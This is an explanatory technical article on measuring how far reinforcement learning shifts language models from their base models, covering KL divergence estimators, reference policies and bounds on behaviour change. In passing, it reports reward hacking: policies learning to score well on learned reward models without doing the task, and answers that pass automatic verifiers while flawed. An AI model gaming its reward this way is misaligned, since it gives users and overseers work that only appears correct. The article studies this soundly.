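# How far reinforcement learning moves language models from their base distribution

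## What does reinforcement learning start from, and what does it change?

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It generates a response by sampling a token, appending it to the text, and repeating. The probability of the response is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens, so for any prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all the responses it could produce. Reinforcement learning (RL) changes this distribution by sampling responses from the model, scoring them, and adjusting the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. We can then ask how far the distribution has moved and which properties of the old distribution the new one keeps.

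### The stages before RL

RL comes late in a model's training. The model is first pretrained to predict the next token over a very large body of text. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document the stages of training more fully than most developers do, because the Allen Institute for AI released the data and checkpoints from every stage. They pretrained their models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. In mid-training they added 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then 50 or 100 billion more, depending on model size, to extend the length of text the model can handle. The result is the base model.

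A base model continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on post-training, compares how two models respond to "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with state governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant model from the Allen Institute, gives his name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

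Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses. Preference optimization often follows. Its most common form, direct preference optimization (DPO), takes pairs of responses and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse, without a separate scoring model. RL comes last or nearly last.

When researchers measure how far reinforcement learning moves a model from a recent base, they start from a model that has already seen some of what post-training teaches. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and worked reasoning traces into mid-training to prepare the model for later stages. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), trained its DeepSeek-V3-Base on web pages and e-books without deliberately adding synthetic data. Its researchers still found that some of those pages contained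 many answers written by OpenAI's models, and they conclude that the base model had already seen a good deal of step-by-step reasoning.

### Where the reward comes from

In RL from human feedback (RLHF), labellers compare responses to the same prompt, and engineers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response a labeller would prefer. The reward model's score then serves as the reward. The classic example is OpenAI's InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the models involved: GPT-3, an SFT model made from GPT-3, a reward model made from the SFT model, and the policy that RL produces.

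RL from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses the same method but replaces the labellers with a model. To build the helpfulness reward for DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek had its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 judge pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the order of the responses randomized, and DeepSeek averaged the verdicts. DeepSeek kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear difference in score.

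Reinforcement learning for reasoning tasks scores responses with automatic checks instead of learned judgments. The Allen Institute's *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) and kept the RLHF objective, but replaced the reward model with a verification function. In DeepSeek's mathematics data, a response earns 1 if its final answer matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. For code, a set of tests determines the reward. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine automatically. It also did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks, because it had observed that over long runs the policy learns to score well without doing the task well (reward hacking).

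A single model can go through all of this. DeepSeek-R1's second RL stage ran for 1,700 steps and combined checkable rewards with preference-based ones, which were used only in the last 400 steps because DeepSeek found that more training on them could lead to reward hacking. So a model called "an RLHF model" or "a reasoning model" has often been trained with a mixture of methods, and its total change has several causes.

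### What one training step does

The update works in much the same way whatever the reward. The model being trained, called the policy, produces responses to a prompt, and each response receives a score. The algorithm converts the score into an *advantage*, which is how much better the response did than expected. A policy-gradient step then changes the weights to make responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

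Two algorithms dominate, and they differ mainly in how they decide what to expect. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains an extra network to predict the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained purely by RL, the group size $G$ was 16. Suppose that 4 of the 16 responses are correct and the reward is 1 or 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong or all 16 are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. The method amplifies differences among responses that the policy already produces,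 so what RL can do with a given kind of response depends heavily on how often the starting model produces it.

Both algorithms also use clipping, which removes the incentive to push a sampled token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set factor. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, ran GRPO on an Olmo 3 model with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.272, so the incentive ends once a rewarded token is 1.272 times as probable as before, or a penalized token 0.8 times as probable. Clipping doesn't limit total change, because the comparison is with the policy that generated the current batch and, as Lambert explains, the ratio starts again from 1 with each new batch. Small changes can therefore accumulate over a long run, such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 10,400 steps. The threshold can also be loose. In DeepSeek-R1's first RL stage, DeepSeek set it to 10, which lets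 the probability of a rewarded output grow elevenfold before clipping applies.

### Putting a number on the change

The standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write $\pi$ for the trained model, $\pi_0$ for the model it is compared with, $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for a response. Then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\right]$$

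The divergence is an average over responses sampled from the trained model. The quantity averaged is the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the trained model and its probability under the other model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise.

Take a question that permits only "yes" or "no", and a model that goes from 20% "yes" to 80% "yes". "Yes" has become four times as probable and "no" a quarter as probable, so the divergence is

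$$0.8 \ln 4 + 0.2 \ln \tfrac{1}{4} = 0.6 \ln 4 \approx 0.83 \text{ nats}$$

KL divergence depends on which of the two models comes first. The usual convention puts the trained model first, which gives heavy weight to anything the trained model does often and the starting model did rarely. Under this convention, a model that moves from 50% to 99% "yes" has a divergence of 0.64 nats from its starting point. A model that moves from 99% to 50% has a divergence of 1.61 nats, because it now often gives an answer that it almost never gave before. Real responses run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, so engineers estimate the divergence from samples and report it per response or per token.

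### Distance from which model?

A KL figure compares two models. In RL work, one is the policy being trained and the other is usually the *reference policy*, a frozen copy that the training software compares with the policy, often to penalize the policy for drifting away. Lambert describes the reference policy as a copy of the policy from before RL, typically the instruction-tuned model rather than the base model.

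This was already true of InstructGPT. OpenAI's researchers penalized divergence from the SFT model at each token, so their KL measures the change from the SFT model to the final policy and excludes the earlier change from GPT-3 to the SFT model.

The KL divergence logged during RL is measured from the SFT model, so it omits some of the change from the base model, and in some cases most of it. Suppose a base model answers "yes" to some question 1% of the time, SFT raises the rate to 20%, and RL raises it to 80%. The logged divergence is 0.83 nats, but the divergence of the final model from the base model is 3.19 nats. Adding the 0.43 nats from SFT to the logged figure gives only 1.26, because KL divergences from successive steps do not sum to the overall divergence. The 3.19 figure is the one needed to judge whether a measurement of the base model still applies to the final model.

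RL runs start from very different points. Some start directly from a base model with no SFT before RL, which *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) calls "zero RL training". Others start after one or more further training stages. Some of the examples below come from *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate DeepSeek's results. The OLMo 2 entry comes from *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study that re-ran that model's later training stages.

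| RL run | Starting model | What lies between the base and the start | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | SFT model made from GPT-3 | SFT | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* |
| OLMo 2, first RLVR stage | Final DPO model | SFT and DPO | *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* |
| OLMo 2, second RLVR stage | Final model of the first RLVR stage | SFT, DPO and earlier RL | *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* |
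| Mini-R1 | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | All of Qwen's own post-training | *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | A small Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Base | Nothing | *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Nothing | *DeepSeek-R1* |

The survey lists DeepSeek-V3-Base as the starting point of both DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1, which is exact only for R1-Zero. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a small set of long reasoning examples, numbering in the thousands, then started RL from the result.

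Even when a run starts from the base model, training may not measure how far the policy moves from it. While training R1-Zero, DeepSeek replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. DeepSeek explained that a policy can move far from its first reference over thousands of steps, and that the updates balance room for exploration against stability. A KL reading against the current reference therefore spans at most 400 of the run's 10,400 steps. Lambert notes that many other reasoning runs drop the KL penalty altogether. Training then requires no reference policy, so anyone who wants to measure the distance has to choose a comparison model afterwards.

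The Olmo 3 checkpoints show the size of the gap in practice, though in response diversity rather than nats. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 responses per prompt from 13 checkpoints on 15 tasks and measured how much the responses to each prompt differed in meaning. In the Think models, which reason at length before answering, SFT removed 62% of the base model's diversity and DPO another 4 points, while RL restored 4 points. In the Instruct models, which answer directly, SFT removed 38%, DPO 23 points and RL only 5. Comparing each final model with its RL starting point therefore shows a shift of 4 or 5 points, while comparing it with the base shows a loss of more than 60. Because RL slightly increased diversity in the Think models, further training does not always move a model further from its base on this measure.

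Diversity is a narrower measure than KL divergence, since a model can change what it says completely and remain just as varied. The averages also hide exceptions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the RL stage alone removed 37% of the base's diversity in the Instruct models. Still, the variants that Ettinger and colleagues trained by RL straight from the base kept 93% of its diversity on average, which suggests that most of the loss in the other two lines came from the stages before RL.

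Newer recipes add more training stages. Lambert describes a pattern that spread in 2026, in which developers train several specialist models with SFT and extensive RL, then train one final model to match them all. Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew on nine such specialists and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra on more than ten. Because no single RL run leads from the base to the released model in these cases, the KL from one run doesn't measure the distance between them.

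### Why the distance matters

Developers and outside researchers measure base models because they can do so before anyone has spent money on the later training stages. Ettinger and colleagues built a suite of tests to guide decisions during base-model training, and they judged candidate mid-training mixes partly by how well the resulting models responded to post-training. Such work assumes that measurements of a base model are at least somewhat informative about the finished model.

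Lambert's "elicitation view" supports this. It holds that post-training mostly draws out abilities the base model already has. By his account, RL for DeepSeek-R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. But he expects the view to hold only for lighter post-training, and the share of compute that leading companies spend on RL is growing. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also lists side effects that accompany gains in reasoning and that accuracy scores do not capture: models less often decline to answer, their confidence matches their accuracy less well, and they follow instructions less faithfully. A researcher who had measured any of these on the base model would need to know whether the result still held after RL.

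## How is the distance between two language models measured?

The KL divergence is an average over every response the trained model could write. There are too many to enumerate, so engineers estimate the average by sampling some responses and adding up the log-ratios token by token. Their choices in doing this can change the reported number a hundredfold for the same two models.

### From tokens to whole responses

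Because token probabilities multiply, the log-ratio between two models splits into a sum:

$$\ln \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \frac{\pi(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t|x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. Hold that earlier text fixed and average over the next token alone, and the result is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at that position. Averaging over the earlier text as well, and adding up the positions, gives the chain rule for KL divergence. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, write it in this form:

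$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x,y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

The sequence KL is the expected sum of the token-level KLs along text that the policy generates, so text that only the reference model would generate contributes nothing to it.

Divergence summed over a response's tokens grows with the length of the response. If the token-level divergence averages 0.01 nats, the sum is 1 nat for a 100-token answer and 100 nats for a 10,000-token chain of reasoning. At 1 nat, a typical response is about 2.7 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. At 100 nats, it is about $10^{43}$ times as probable, even though the average shift per token is the same. A summed divergence for RLHF on short chat answers therefore can't be compared with one for long reasoning traces unless we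 know how long the responses were.

Sequence KL indicates how unlikely the reference model would be to write the whole response, and per-token KL measures how much the next-token distribution has shifted at an average point. Neither is the one correct measure to report, and the two can move in opposite directions during a run. If a policy starts out writing 500-token responses at 0.02 nats per token and ends up writing 5,000-token responses at 0.01, its per-token KL halves while its sequence KL rises from 10 nats to 50.

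Per-token figures also depend on the averaging method. If a 100-token response accumulates 5 nats and a 1,900-token response accumulates 19, dividing total nats by total tokens gives 0.012 nats per token. Averaging the two per-response rates gives 0.03, because the short response then counts as much as the long one.

### Which model comes first

Researchers use the name "reverse KL" for both orders of KL divergence, so writing out the order is safer. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the divergence with the policy first, while Tang and Munos use "reverse" for the divergence with the reference model first.

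The policy-first divergence barely reflects behaviour that the policy has lost. Suppose the reference model solves a type of problem by method A half the time and by method B half the time, and that after RL the policy uses B once in a million attempts. The policy-first divergence is 0.69 nats. It would still be 0.69 if B vanished completely, because the average is taken over the policy's own outputs, and almost all of those now use A. The reference-first divergence is 6.2 nats and grows without limit as B gets rarer.

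The reference-first order has the opposite weakness. It gives little weight to new behaviour in the policy, because it averages over the reference model's samples, which almost never contain that behaviour. Suppose the policy does something in 1% of its responses that the reference model did in one response in a million. The policy-first divergence is 0.08 nats, but the reference-first divergence is only 0.01.

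The order also affects what a model learns when training minimizes the divergence. If the model cannot match the target exactly, putting the target first typically produces a mode-covering fit, which spreads over everything the target does. Putting the fitted model first often produces a mode-seeking fit, which settles on part of the target (Amos, 2026, *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*). Course notes from the University of Edinburgh give an example of mode-covering in which the target has two peaks and the best single-peaked fit centres on implausible values between them.

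This intuition may not carry over to language models trained by RL. In a 2026 study cited by Shah and colleagues, GX-Chen and colleagues attribute coverage mainly to the strength of the penalty and the scale of the rewards relative to the reference probabilities. The order of the two models still matters when comparing results across papers, because KL penalties in RL usually target the divergence with the policy first, while an empirical law relating KL to forgetting uses the divergence with the starting model first.

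### Estimating the divergence from samples

Engineers estimate a policy-first KL by sampling responses from the policy and recording the probability that each model assigns to them. Schulman's (2020) blog post *Approximating KL Divergence* compares three formulas for turning those probabilities into an estimate. All three use the ratio of the reference model's probability to the policy's, $r = \pi_0(y)/\pi(y)$, where $y$ can be a single token or a whole response.

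| Estimator | Formula | Bias at a true KL of 0.005 | Spread at 0.005 | Bias at a true KL of 0.5 | Spread at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | $-\ln r$ | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | $\tfrac{1}{2}(\ln r)^2$ | 0.2% | 1.42 | 25% | 1.73 |
| k3 | $(r-1) - \ln r$ | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

The figures come from Schulman's test on pairs of normal distributions. Bias is the average error and spread is the standard deviation of a single sample, both divided by the true value.

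The k1 estimator is the definition of KL applied to one sample. It is right on average but noisy, since many samples give a negative value while the true divergence is never negative. At a true KL of 0.005, reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true value takes about 40,000 samples with k1 and about 200 with k3.

The k2 estimator is never negative, and it works well when the two models are close because its average then behaves almost exactly like KL. Its bias becomes noticeable when the models are further apart. The k3 estimator adds $r-1$ to k1. This term averages zero over the policy's samples and tends to be high when k1 is low, so adding it cancels some of the noise without changing the average.

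For the yes-or-no model that goes from 20% "yes" to 80% "yes", the true KL is 0.83 nats. A sampled "yes" gives 1.39 under k1 and 0.64 under k3, and a sampled "no" gives −1.39 under k1 and 1.61 under k3. Both estimators average 0.83 when the answers are weighted by their new probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2. Under k2, both answers give 0.96, which is about 15% too high.

Schulman concluded that k3 appeared to be strictly better than k2, but his test distributions were close together. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) tested the estimators on whole responses from GPT-2, a small language model they had tuned to write positive film reviews. They drew 4,000 samples for each of 512 prompts. With one sample per prompt, k1 averaged 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 averaged 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54.

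The trouble came from the rare negative reviews that the tuned model still wrote, which the original model considered far more probable than the tuned model did. For such a review $r$ is enormous, and k3 contains $r$ itself, while k1 contains only its logarithm. Amini and colleagues attribute the wrong average to numerical instability in computing $r$, since k3 is unbiased in exact arithmetic. RL software usually applies k3 to single tokens, where ratios tend to stay closer to 1, so the problem mainly affects whole-response estimates and policies that have moved far from the original model.

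At each position of a sampled response, both models compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary, but k1 uses only the probabilities of the sampled token. Amini and colleagues propose computing the exact KL between the two next-token distributions at each position and adding up the results, which applies the chain rule directly to sampled text. This estimate is unbiased, is never negative and never has a higher variance than k1. In the film-review test it gave 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.11. It takes little computation compared with generating the text, but the software has to keep full distributions from both models.

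They also used the method to compute the penalty during RL, training 18 models with it and 18 with a k1-style estimate at various penalty strengths. The new method produced the best available trade-offs between reward and KL in 76% of cases.

Any of these estimates can be wrong if the scored text comes from the wrong source. According to the documentation of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, k3 is unbiased only if the scored tokens are sampled from the model that comes first in the divergence. On other text, k3 still gives a non-negative number, but that number does not estimate the KL divergence in either direction.

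The other problem is rounding. Amos shows that when two models are nearly equal, standard 32-bit code can round two different log-probabilities to the same value, making the computed difference zero. Lower-precision formats make this worse. His examples test only the arithmetic, not its effect on training runs, but they are a reason to distrust very small per-token measurements.

### The estimator inside the training objective

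Training software also uses these estimators to build the KL penalty, and an estimator that is right on average can still give the wrong update. The penalty can go in one of two places. Shah and colleagues note that RLHF in the style of InstructGPT puts it in the reward, while GRPO popularized adding it to the loss, which is the quantity that the software differentiates. To see why the place matters, write $\hat{K}$ for the estimator. The gradient of its average has two parts:

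$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\hat{K}] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\nabla \hat{K}] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\hat{K}\, \nabla \ln \pi(y|x)]$$

The $\nabla \hat{K}$ term describes how the estimate changes on fixed responses, and the $\nabla \ln \pi$ term describes how the mixture of responses changes. Putting the estimator in the loss gives only the $\nabla \hat{K}$ term, because automatic differentiation doesn't pass through sampling. Putting it in the reward gives only the $\nabla \ln \pi$ term.

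For k1, the gradient of the loss term averages exactly zero, and all the useful gradient comes from the reward term. Using k1 in the reward therefore gives the correct update, while using it in the loss adds noise and no effective penalty. For k3, the loss term pulls the policy towards the reference model, but it follows the gradient of the reference-first divergence at each token. Tang and Munos regard this as a bug that happens to regularize the policy.

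The gradients from using k3 in the reward and in the loss must add up to the correct gradient, so using it only in the reward gives the correct gradient minus the gradient of the reference-first KL. When the policy is close to the reference model, the correct and reference-first gradients nearly cancel, leaving almost no penalty. When it is further away, subtracting the reference-first gradient can push the policy to stop doing things that the reference model does.

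Shah and colleagues tested all four combinations. They first used a toy model of binary sequences, for which they could calculate the true gradient, and found that only k1 in the reward gave unbiased gradients. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH set of competition problems, with penalty coefficients β from 0.05 to 1.

| Estimator and place | Average gradient | Training on MATH |
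|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in several runs |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Reference-first KL, token by token | Stable |

With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was unstable at β = 1, and the paper's text and a figure caption conflict on whether it was stable at 0.1.

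Of the two stable choices, k1 in the reward gave better models than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores were on average 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics tests and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama gained more on mathematics (16%) than on the sciences (4%). Shah and colleagues tracked the reference-first KL and the entropy of the policy to look for a cause, but neither explained the gap in scores.

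When training used samples from an older version of the policy, as large runs often do to save time, none of the four combinations gave an unbiased gradient, but the same two remained stable.

The experiments left out k2. Its value is biased, but its gradient in the loss is correct for a single sampled token or for a response treated as one unit. Tang and Munos, *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) all derive this result. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* proposes reporting the value of k3 while updating with the gradient of k2, and notes that the k2 gradient also becomes biased once the samples come from an older policy.

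*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) provides some experimental support for k2. Training collapsed with k1, had gradient spikes with k3, and was stable only with k2. But diffusion models generate text by filling in many tokens at once, and the study applied the estimators to whole sequences, so its result may not transfer to ordinary language models.

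The difference between using k3 in the loss and using the correct gradient depends on how far the policy is from the reference model. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH and found that the two methods gave similar trade-offs between reward and KL. They suspect that the policy stayed close enough to the reference model for the two orders of KL to be nearly equal. They then trained the same model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting from a large divergence. The correct gradient reduced the KL, while k3 in the loss barely did. A gradient that also accounted for each token's effect on later tokens reduced the KL even faster.

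Papers that report the same β may therefore have applied different penalties. A run with k1 in the loss effectively had no penalty.

### Other measures of distance

The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares each model with the average of the two, $m = \tfrac{1}{2}(\pi + \pi_0)$:

$$\text{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, m)$$

*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) uses Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence to compare next-token distributions before and after reasoning RL, and finds that they barely change at most positions. The paper gives three reasons for preferring JS to Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. JS is symmetric, so the order of the two models doesn't matter. It never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, so a few extreme tokens cannot dominate an average. It also stays finite when one model gives a token zero probability,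 which happens whenever software keeps only the most probable tokens.

JS divergence works well for finding the positions where two models disagree, but because it has an upper limit, it barely distinguishes a large disagreement from an enormous one. If the policy always picks a token to which the reference model gave a probability of one in a thousand, JS is 0.689 nats and KL is 6.9 nats. If that probability was one in a billion, JS is 0.693 nats and KL is 20.7 nats. JS also has no chain rule, so token-level JS values do not add up to a JS divergence for the whole response.

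A narrower comparison uses token rank. Researchers sort the reference model's candidates for the next token by probability and find where the policy's choice ranks. Another measure, top-k overlap, counts how many of the k most probable tokens the two models share. Both help show whether RL has promoted tokens that were already strong candidates or brought in tokens to which the reference model gave very little probability. Neither measures how much the probabilities changed. A token can fall from 90% to 51% and still rank first, and two tokens near 50% can swap ranks after a shift of a fraction of a percentage point.

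Perplexity is useful when the trained model's probabilities are unavailable and only its text is at hand. The base model's perplexity on that text is the exponential of its average negative log-probability per token, so text that the base model finds improbable scores high. The drawback follows from an identity that Amos uses for KL and cross-entropy. Per token, and on the policy's own samples,

$$\ln(\text{perplexity}) = \text{entropy of the policy} + \text{KL of the policy from the base}$$

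The base model's perplexity on the trained model's text therefore depends on both the distance between the models and the trained model's randomness. Suppose a policy starts with an entropy of 0.30 nats per token and a KL from the base model of 0.01. The base model's perplexity on its text is 1.36. If RL then lowers the entropy to 0.10 and raises the KL to 0.10, perplexity falls to 1.22. The base model now assigns the policy's text a higher average probability per token, even though the KL is ten times as large. Low perplexity shows that the base model could plausibly have written the text, but not that the two models would write it equally often.

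Researchers can measure the distance between two models' weights without prompts or sampling. They subtract one model's parameters from the other's and report the size of the difference, or the share of parameters that changed. This can show where in the network training made its changes, but it is a poor guide to how behaviour changed. Swapping two internal units together with all their connections produces a nonzero distance but leaves every output identical. A small change in weights that feed many later computations can substantially change what the model writes. The two models must have the same architecture, and the measure works best for checkpoints of a single run.

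### Reading a KL figure

Readers can't interpret a reported KL of 0.05 without knowing which two models it compares and which comes first. The reference may be an SFT model or a copy of the policy from a few hundred steps earlier. Readers also need to know whether the figure is per token or per response, and how long the responses were. For example, the film-review figure of 6.76 nats would be 0.14 nats per token over 50 tokens and 0.014 over 500.

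The measured distance depends on the prompts, because RL on one subject may not shift a model equally on others. Shah and colleagues, for example, measured the distance separately on mathematics problems and biology questions while training a model on mathematics. An average over a mixed set of prompts depends on the proportion of each subject in the set.

Temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's distribution before sampling, can change the measured divergence severalfold. In the yes-or-no example, moving from 20% to 80% "yes" gives a divergence of 0.83 nats at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the same two models answer "yes" 6% and 94% of the time, and the divergence is 2.45 nats. If engineers sample at one temperature and compute probabilities at another, the sampled tokens don't come from the distribution in the formula, and the estimate may not converge to the true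 divergence.

Truncation raises a similar problem. Many systems sample only from the most probable tokens and set the probability of the rest to zero. If the reference model's truncated distribution excludes a token that the policy can still produce, the KL divergence is infinite. Researchers who truncate have to report that they did and how they treated those tokens.

A clear report might look like this: "The final policy's KL divergence from the pretrained base, KL(policy || base), averaged 12 nats per response on 500 held-out mathematics problems. We sampled responses at temperature 1 without truncation, and their mean length was 900 tokens."

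## How much can behaviour change within a given KL divergence?

A KL figure is easier to interpret when we relate it to how often a model does something. For one prompt and one behaviour, such as refusing a request, let $p$ be the share of the starting model's responses that show the behaviour, and $q$ the trained model's share. The sequence KL limits how far apart $p$ and $q$ can be, strictly at 0.01 nats and very loosely at 10 nats.

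### The cost of making a behaviour more common

Sort all possible responses into those that show the behaviour and those that don't. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, includes a derivation that splits the KL divergence exactly along such a line:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} + q\,D_{\text{with}} + (1-q)\,D_{\text{without}}$$

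$D_{\text{with}}$ compares the two models only on responses that show the behaviour, and $D_{\text{without}}$ compares them only on the rest. Both are KL divergences, so neither can be negative, and dropping them leaves a lower bound:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \;\geq\; q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which states that merging outcomes into coarser categories cannot increase the divergence between two distributions. It applies to any behaviour that each response either shows or doesn't.

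Raising a behaviour from 0.1% to 50% of responses costs at least $0.5 \ln 500 + 0.5 \ln(0.5/0.999)$, or about 2.8 nats. Going from one in a million to certainty costs at least 13.8. Read the other way, the bound gives the highest rate that a given sequence KL permits:

| Rate in the starting model | 0.1 nats | 1 nat | 5 nats | 10 nats | 20 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 36% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
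| 0.1% | 3.7% | 22% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| One in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 41% | 76% | 100% |

The KL divergence needed to make a rare behaviour common grows only logarithmically with its initial rarity. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) apply the inequality to training on hard mathematics problems. If a model finds a correct solution once in $N$ attempts, raising its success rate to $\eta$ requires a KL divergence of roughly $\eta \ln N - H(\eta)$ nats, where $H(\eta)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability $\eta$. Reaching a 90% success rate requires about 2.2 nats for a problem the model initially solves once in 16 attempts, and about 6.3 nats for one it solves once in 1,600. Rao and colleagues see even this logarithmic growth as a possible source of unstable training, and they propose correcting failed attempts instead of searching for rarer successes.

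The budget in the table is for the whole response. At 0.01 nats per token, a 2,000-token response accumulates 20 nats, more than the 13.8 needed to make a one-in-a-million behaviour certain. The change need not be spread evenly. If a single token commits the model to the behaviour, all 13.8 nats can fall on that token while every other next-token distribution stays the same. The average over the 2,000 tokens is then 0.007 nats.

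Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, advise people who fine-tune language models to think in terms of total KL for this reason. They trained a policy to write a teacher's side of a conversation within a fixed KL budget for the whole episode, and it learned to give empty replies. When they lengthened the conversation without raising the budget, the per-token KL fell, but empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Most of the KL came from the policy's first few replies, after which the base model itself tended to continue the pattern.

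### The cheapest policy that always succeeds

If the behaviour is success on a task and we want it every time, then $q = 1$ and the bound becomes $\ln(1/p)$. The only other term left in the exact formula is $D_{\text{with}}$, which is zero when the successful responses keep their original proportions. Among policies that always succeed, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model is therefore the starting model conditioned on success. We could sample from it without any training by drawing responses from the starting model until one succeeds.

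Conditioning the starting model on success divides the probability of every successful response by its success rate $p$, so each log-ratio is $\ln(1/p)$, and so is their average, the KL divergence. For a 1% success rate this comes to 4.6 nats. RL need not find this conditioned model, and any other policy that always succeeds has a higher KL divergence from the starting model, by exactly its KL divergence from the conditioned model. For example, if the starting model with a 1% success rate has 1,000 equally likely ways to succeed and the trained model uses only one of them, the increase is $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats, for a total of 11.5.

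Over a set of prompts, the minimum KL divergence needed to succeed every time is the average of $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the starting model's success rate on each prompt. This can be far higher than the value calculated from the average success rate. Suppose the starting model solves half the problems in a test 90% of the time and the other half 0.1% of the time. Its overall score is 45%, and $\ln(1/0.45)$ is only 0.8 nats. But solving every problem every time requires an average divergence of at least 3.5 nats, almost all of it from the hard half.

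"Success" here means whatever the reward checks. Rao and colleagues asked human experts to re-examine mathematics answers that had passed an automatic verifier. On problems where a passing answer appeared within two attempts, the experts rejected 28% of the passing answers. On problems that took five to eight attempts, they rejected 49%. Two language models used as judges rejected far fewer, at most 24% on the hardest group. Conditioning a model on passing this verifier would not change the proportion of passing answers that are flawed, so the always-passing policy with the lowest KL divergence from the base model would still often be wrong on hard problems.

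### Best-of-n as a yardstick

Best-of-n sampling draws $n$ responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest reward. It changes no weights, but it does define a new distribution over responses, and researchers often use that distribution's KL divergence to give a sense of scale:

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

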